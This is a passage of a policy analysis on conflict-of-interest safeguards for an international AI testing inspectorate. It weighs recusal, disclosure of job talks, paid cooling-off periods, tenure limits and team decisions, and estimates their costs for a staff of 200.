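Barring inspectors from testing their former employers' models would exclude few people from each test in a large organisation. If 60 of an inspectorate's 200 staff had come from labs, 12 from each of five, each lab's tests would lose 12 possible testers, or 6 per cent of the staff. The rule would affect small specialities more. If only four people could test for biological weapons risks and two had come from the same lab, half the team would be unable to test that lab's new models.

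The evidence that former employers influence regulators is weak, as the studies of US lawyers and broadcasting commissioners gave mixed results. Recusal would also not remove a bias like Irving's "AI lab blinders", which would apply to every lab's models. An inspector recused from OpenAI's models could still help OpenAI by being hard on Anthropic's, which is a realistic worry with so few competitors.

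### Disclosing job talks

The hope of a job probably influences people most when they have a particular employer in mind, as the findings on Moody's analysts in their last year at the firm suggest. When a tester discloses job talks with a lab, a manager can move the tester to another lab's models before the talks go further.

US law already forbids testers from working on a company's models while negotiating a job there. Under the British rules, staff should approach their personnel department early and should not accept an offer before getting approval, but they are not clearly required to report job talks. Members of the EU panel must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change, which presumably covers a job offer.

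Disclosure costs almost nothing, but it can be unpleasant for the employee, whose talks may not lead to a job. It would also become useless if testers had to report every message from a recruiter. Requiring disclosure at the first interview seems better. Under that rule, Farkas would have told his agency at least two months earlier than he did.

Staff may not report their job talks with labs. A testing body could make this riskier by asking labs to state when the talks began whenever they hire one of its staff. Labs might agree, since they already cooperate with the testers voluntarily. This would still miss someone who softens a report in the hope of an offer nobody has mentioned yet.

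### Cooling-off periods, paid and unpaid

A cooling-off period makes a future industry job less valuable to an inspector and lets confidential knowledge go out of date. Both effects should be stronger in AI than in slower-moving fields. Some researchers told Axios that they feared losing their bargaining power as AI takes over more of the work, so an inspector who has to wait a year may never get as good an offer again.

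In the earlier job-offer model, leniency had an expected gain of $40,000 and an expected cost of $25,000. With a 10 per cent chance each year that the offer would lapse, a two-year wait was too short to make leniency unprofitable. If the chance in AI is 30 per cent, the gain falls to $28,000 after one year and $19,600 after two, so a two-year wait is long enough. But this assumes a job worth an extra $2 million. If a lab's offer is worth an extra $10 million, the gain after two years is still $98,000, nearly four times the expected cost.

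Studies of other fields give only moderate support for restricting where inspectors can work after they leave. Such restrictions seem to have made American insurance commissioners stricter, but they had no lasting effect on electricity prices. In an AI inspectorate, they would probably help more by protecting secrets than by changing inspectors' incentives, and a restriction of six months to a year may be long enough to protect those secrets.

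A senior researcher who waits a year without pay to start a job worth $986,000 loses at least that year's income and some skill. An unpaid waiting period would be hardest on people without savings and might deter good candidates. The British rules let a department pay someone during a waiting period if it can't find them other work. Pay removes most of the hardship, but it also gives staff a small extra reason to leave.

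Limiting the ban to labs whose models the tester has examined would seldom help, since the tester may have examined models from all of them. The ban is also hard to enforce, because a former tester can advise a lab informally or join a small company that the lab later buys. An international body would have particular trouble enforcing it against a lab in a country that did not recognise the body's rules, but it could hold back part of each tester's pay until the waiting period ended.

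A more precise rule could be modelled on US restrictions on trade negotiators. Under section 207, officials who took part in trade or treaty negotiations may not, for a year, use certain confidential information to advise anyone about them, even behind the scenes. A similar rule would bar testers from using what they learned from an unreleased model but leave them free to take the job. It would be harder to enforce than a ban on the job itself, since only the lab would know what its new employee had told it.

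### Tenure limits

The IAEA and the OPCW have seven-year limits on service, which weaken old ties. A similar limit might hardly ever apply in AI. If people leave at a constant rate after an average of three years, only about one in ten recruits will still be there after seven.

A shorter tenure limit would affect more people, but it would push them towards the labs when the inspectorate should be trying to keep them. The IAEA's argument that turnover brings fresh knowledge is stronger in AI than in nuclear work, but an inspectorate can also get that knowledge by hiring new people while keeping experienced ones. Nothing in the IAEA's or OPCW's experience shows that a tenure limit made inspections stricter.

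### Team decisions with published reasons

A company gains less from one friendly inspector if the inspector has to persuade several colleagues, and a written explanation makes an odd judgment easier to notice. Both measures protect against loyalty and the hope of a job, without anyone having to know which inspector has a conflict of interest.

The EU panel already works partly this way. It needs a majority to send the AI Office a formal alert about a model's risks, and the secretariat must publish the opinions the panel gives in its work for the office, except where they contain trade secrets or other protected information.

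The evidence for team decisions is mostly indirect. The clearest favours to future employers came from patent examiners and credit analysts, whose work depended heavily on one person's judgment. Having two teams test some models separately would add another check but double the work on those models. Publishing a full account of how testers broke a model's safeguards would help people who want to do the same. The inspectorate could publish its overall judgment and reasons at once, and the method after the company had fixed the flaw.

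Teams give much less protection if all their members hope to work for the same five labs. A government can also stop publication at any time, as the US centre's silence has shown.

### The cost for an inspectorate of 200

To compare these costs, suppose that an international inspectorate employs 200 testers at €120,000 a year each, and pays everyone who leaves the same amount for a year's cooling-off. If everyone stays for exactly seven years and starting dates are evenly spread, about 29 people leave each year. If the average stay is three years, about 67 do. A three-year average is quite plausible. According to Nolan, OpenAI had kept only 67 per cent of the people it hired over the previous two years, and Anthropic 80 per cent, though both paid far more than any inspectorate could.

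Suppose also that a new inspector needs a year of training before doing useful work alone. A year is the lower end of the IAEA's estimate for its own recruits.

| | Everyone stays seven years | Average stay of three years |
|---|---|---|
| Departures each year | 29 | 67 |
| Paid cooling-off each year | €3.5 million | €8.0 million |
| Fully trained people out of 200 | 171 | 133 |
| Total staff needed to have 200 fully trained | 233 | 300 |
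| Departures each year from that larger staff | 33 | 100 |
| Paid cooling-off for the larger staff | €4.0 million | €12.0 million |

Salaries for 200 people come to €24 million. Paying everyone who leaves for a cooling-off year adds about 15 per cent to that in the first case and a third in the second. Training makes the difference larger, because with an average stay of three years the inspectorate has to employ 100 extra people to have 200 who are trained. The extra salaries come to €12 million, and together with the cooling-off payments they double the original wage bill.

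If the average stay rose from three years to four, 50 of the original 200 staff would leave each year instead of 67, and 150 would be trained instead of 133. The cooling-off bill would fall from €8 million to €6 million. The €2 million saved would pay for a €10,000 raise for each employee, although that would do little to match offers from the labs.

The example probably overstates the burden of cooling-off periods, because many people who leave do not join a lab. It understates the burden of training if experienced testers have to spend much of their time teaching. A recruit from a frontier lab might need only a few weeks of training, which is one reason an inspectorate would want to hire such people despite their ties to the industry.

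### Proposals for staffing an international body

Published proposals cover international scientific panels and national laboratories in much more detail than the staffing of an international AI inspectorate. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) considers how the UN's panel could balance scientific rigour with legitimacy among states. Tucker and colleagues want that panel to publish full declarations of interests and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. They also propose pooled funding, so that no government pays for a particular piece of work, and a firewall between the scientists and the UN office that supports them. An inspectorate could use all four ideas, and the IAEA already pays its inspectors from pooled funds.

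The Federation of American Scientists wants the US Commerce Department to sponsor a national AI laboratory. An outside organisation would run it, as universities and companies run other federal research centres, so it could hire without the usual limits on federal pay. It might start with a few dozen researchers and support staff and a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars. The proposal's model for a full-sized version is an existing software institute with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. Setting up such a centre has recently taken about 18 months.

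The proposal does not mention that section 207 would probably not cover the laboratory's researchers, because they would work for the outside organisation rather than the government. The laboratory's contract with the government would therefore have to set rules on their later jobs. An international body would also have to write its own rules, but it could at least set pay and employment restrictions together.

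### The objection that good people would stay away

The strongest objection to strict rules is that they would leave an inspectorate without people who understand the models. US law already allows for this to some extent, with waivers for posts that the one-year contact ban makes hard to fill. The pay gap makes the problem more serious in AI, because someone who has turned down several hundred thousand dollars a year to work for the public may not also accept a forced sale of shares and an unpaid year after leaving.

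Advisory panels have not had this trouble. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats on its panel, although the *Open Call for Candidates* had said the work was unpaid. The EU found 60 experts for its panel, although members could not work for an AI provider during their term. But panel members keep their other jobs, and many people who would give a few weeks a year to a prestigious committee would not leave a lab for a full-time post. The number of applicants is also a poor guide to how many could test a frontier model.

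Strict employment rules do not seem to be holding back recruitment at the US centre. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* said in September 2026 that none of its six teams was hiring. The UK institute has recruited people who turned down far better-paid jobs, under rules that let its department impose a wait of up to two years. This suggests candidates will tolerate the possibility of a wait, though not necessarily a certain one.

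The objection is therefore much stronger against a long unpaid cooling-off period than against recusal, team decisions or disclosure of job talks, which burden candidates little. An inspectorate that wanted some waiting period could limit it to people who join a lab after seeing a competitor's unreleased model, and pay them for six months. If a third of the 67 people who left the hypothetical inspectorate each year fit that description, the rule would cost about €1.3 million a year instead of €8 million.
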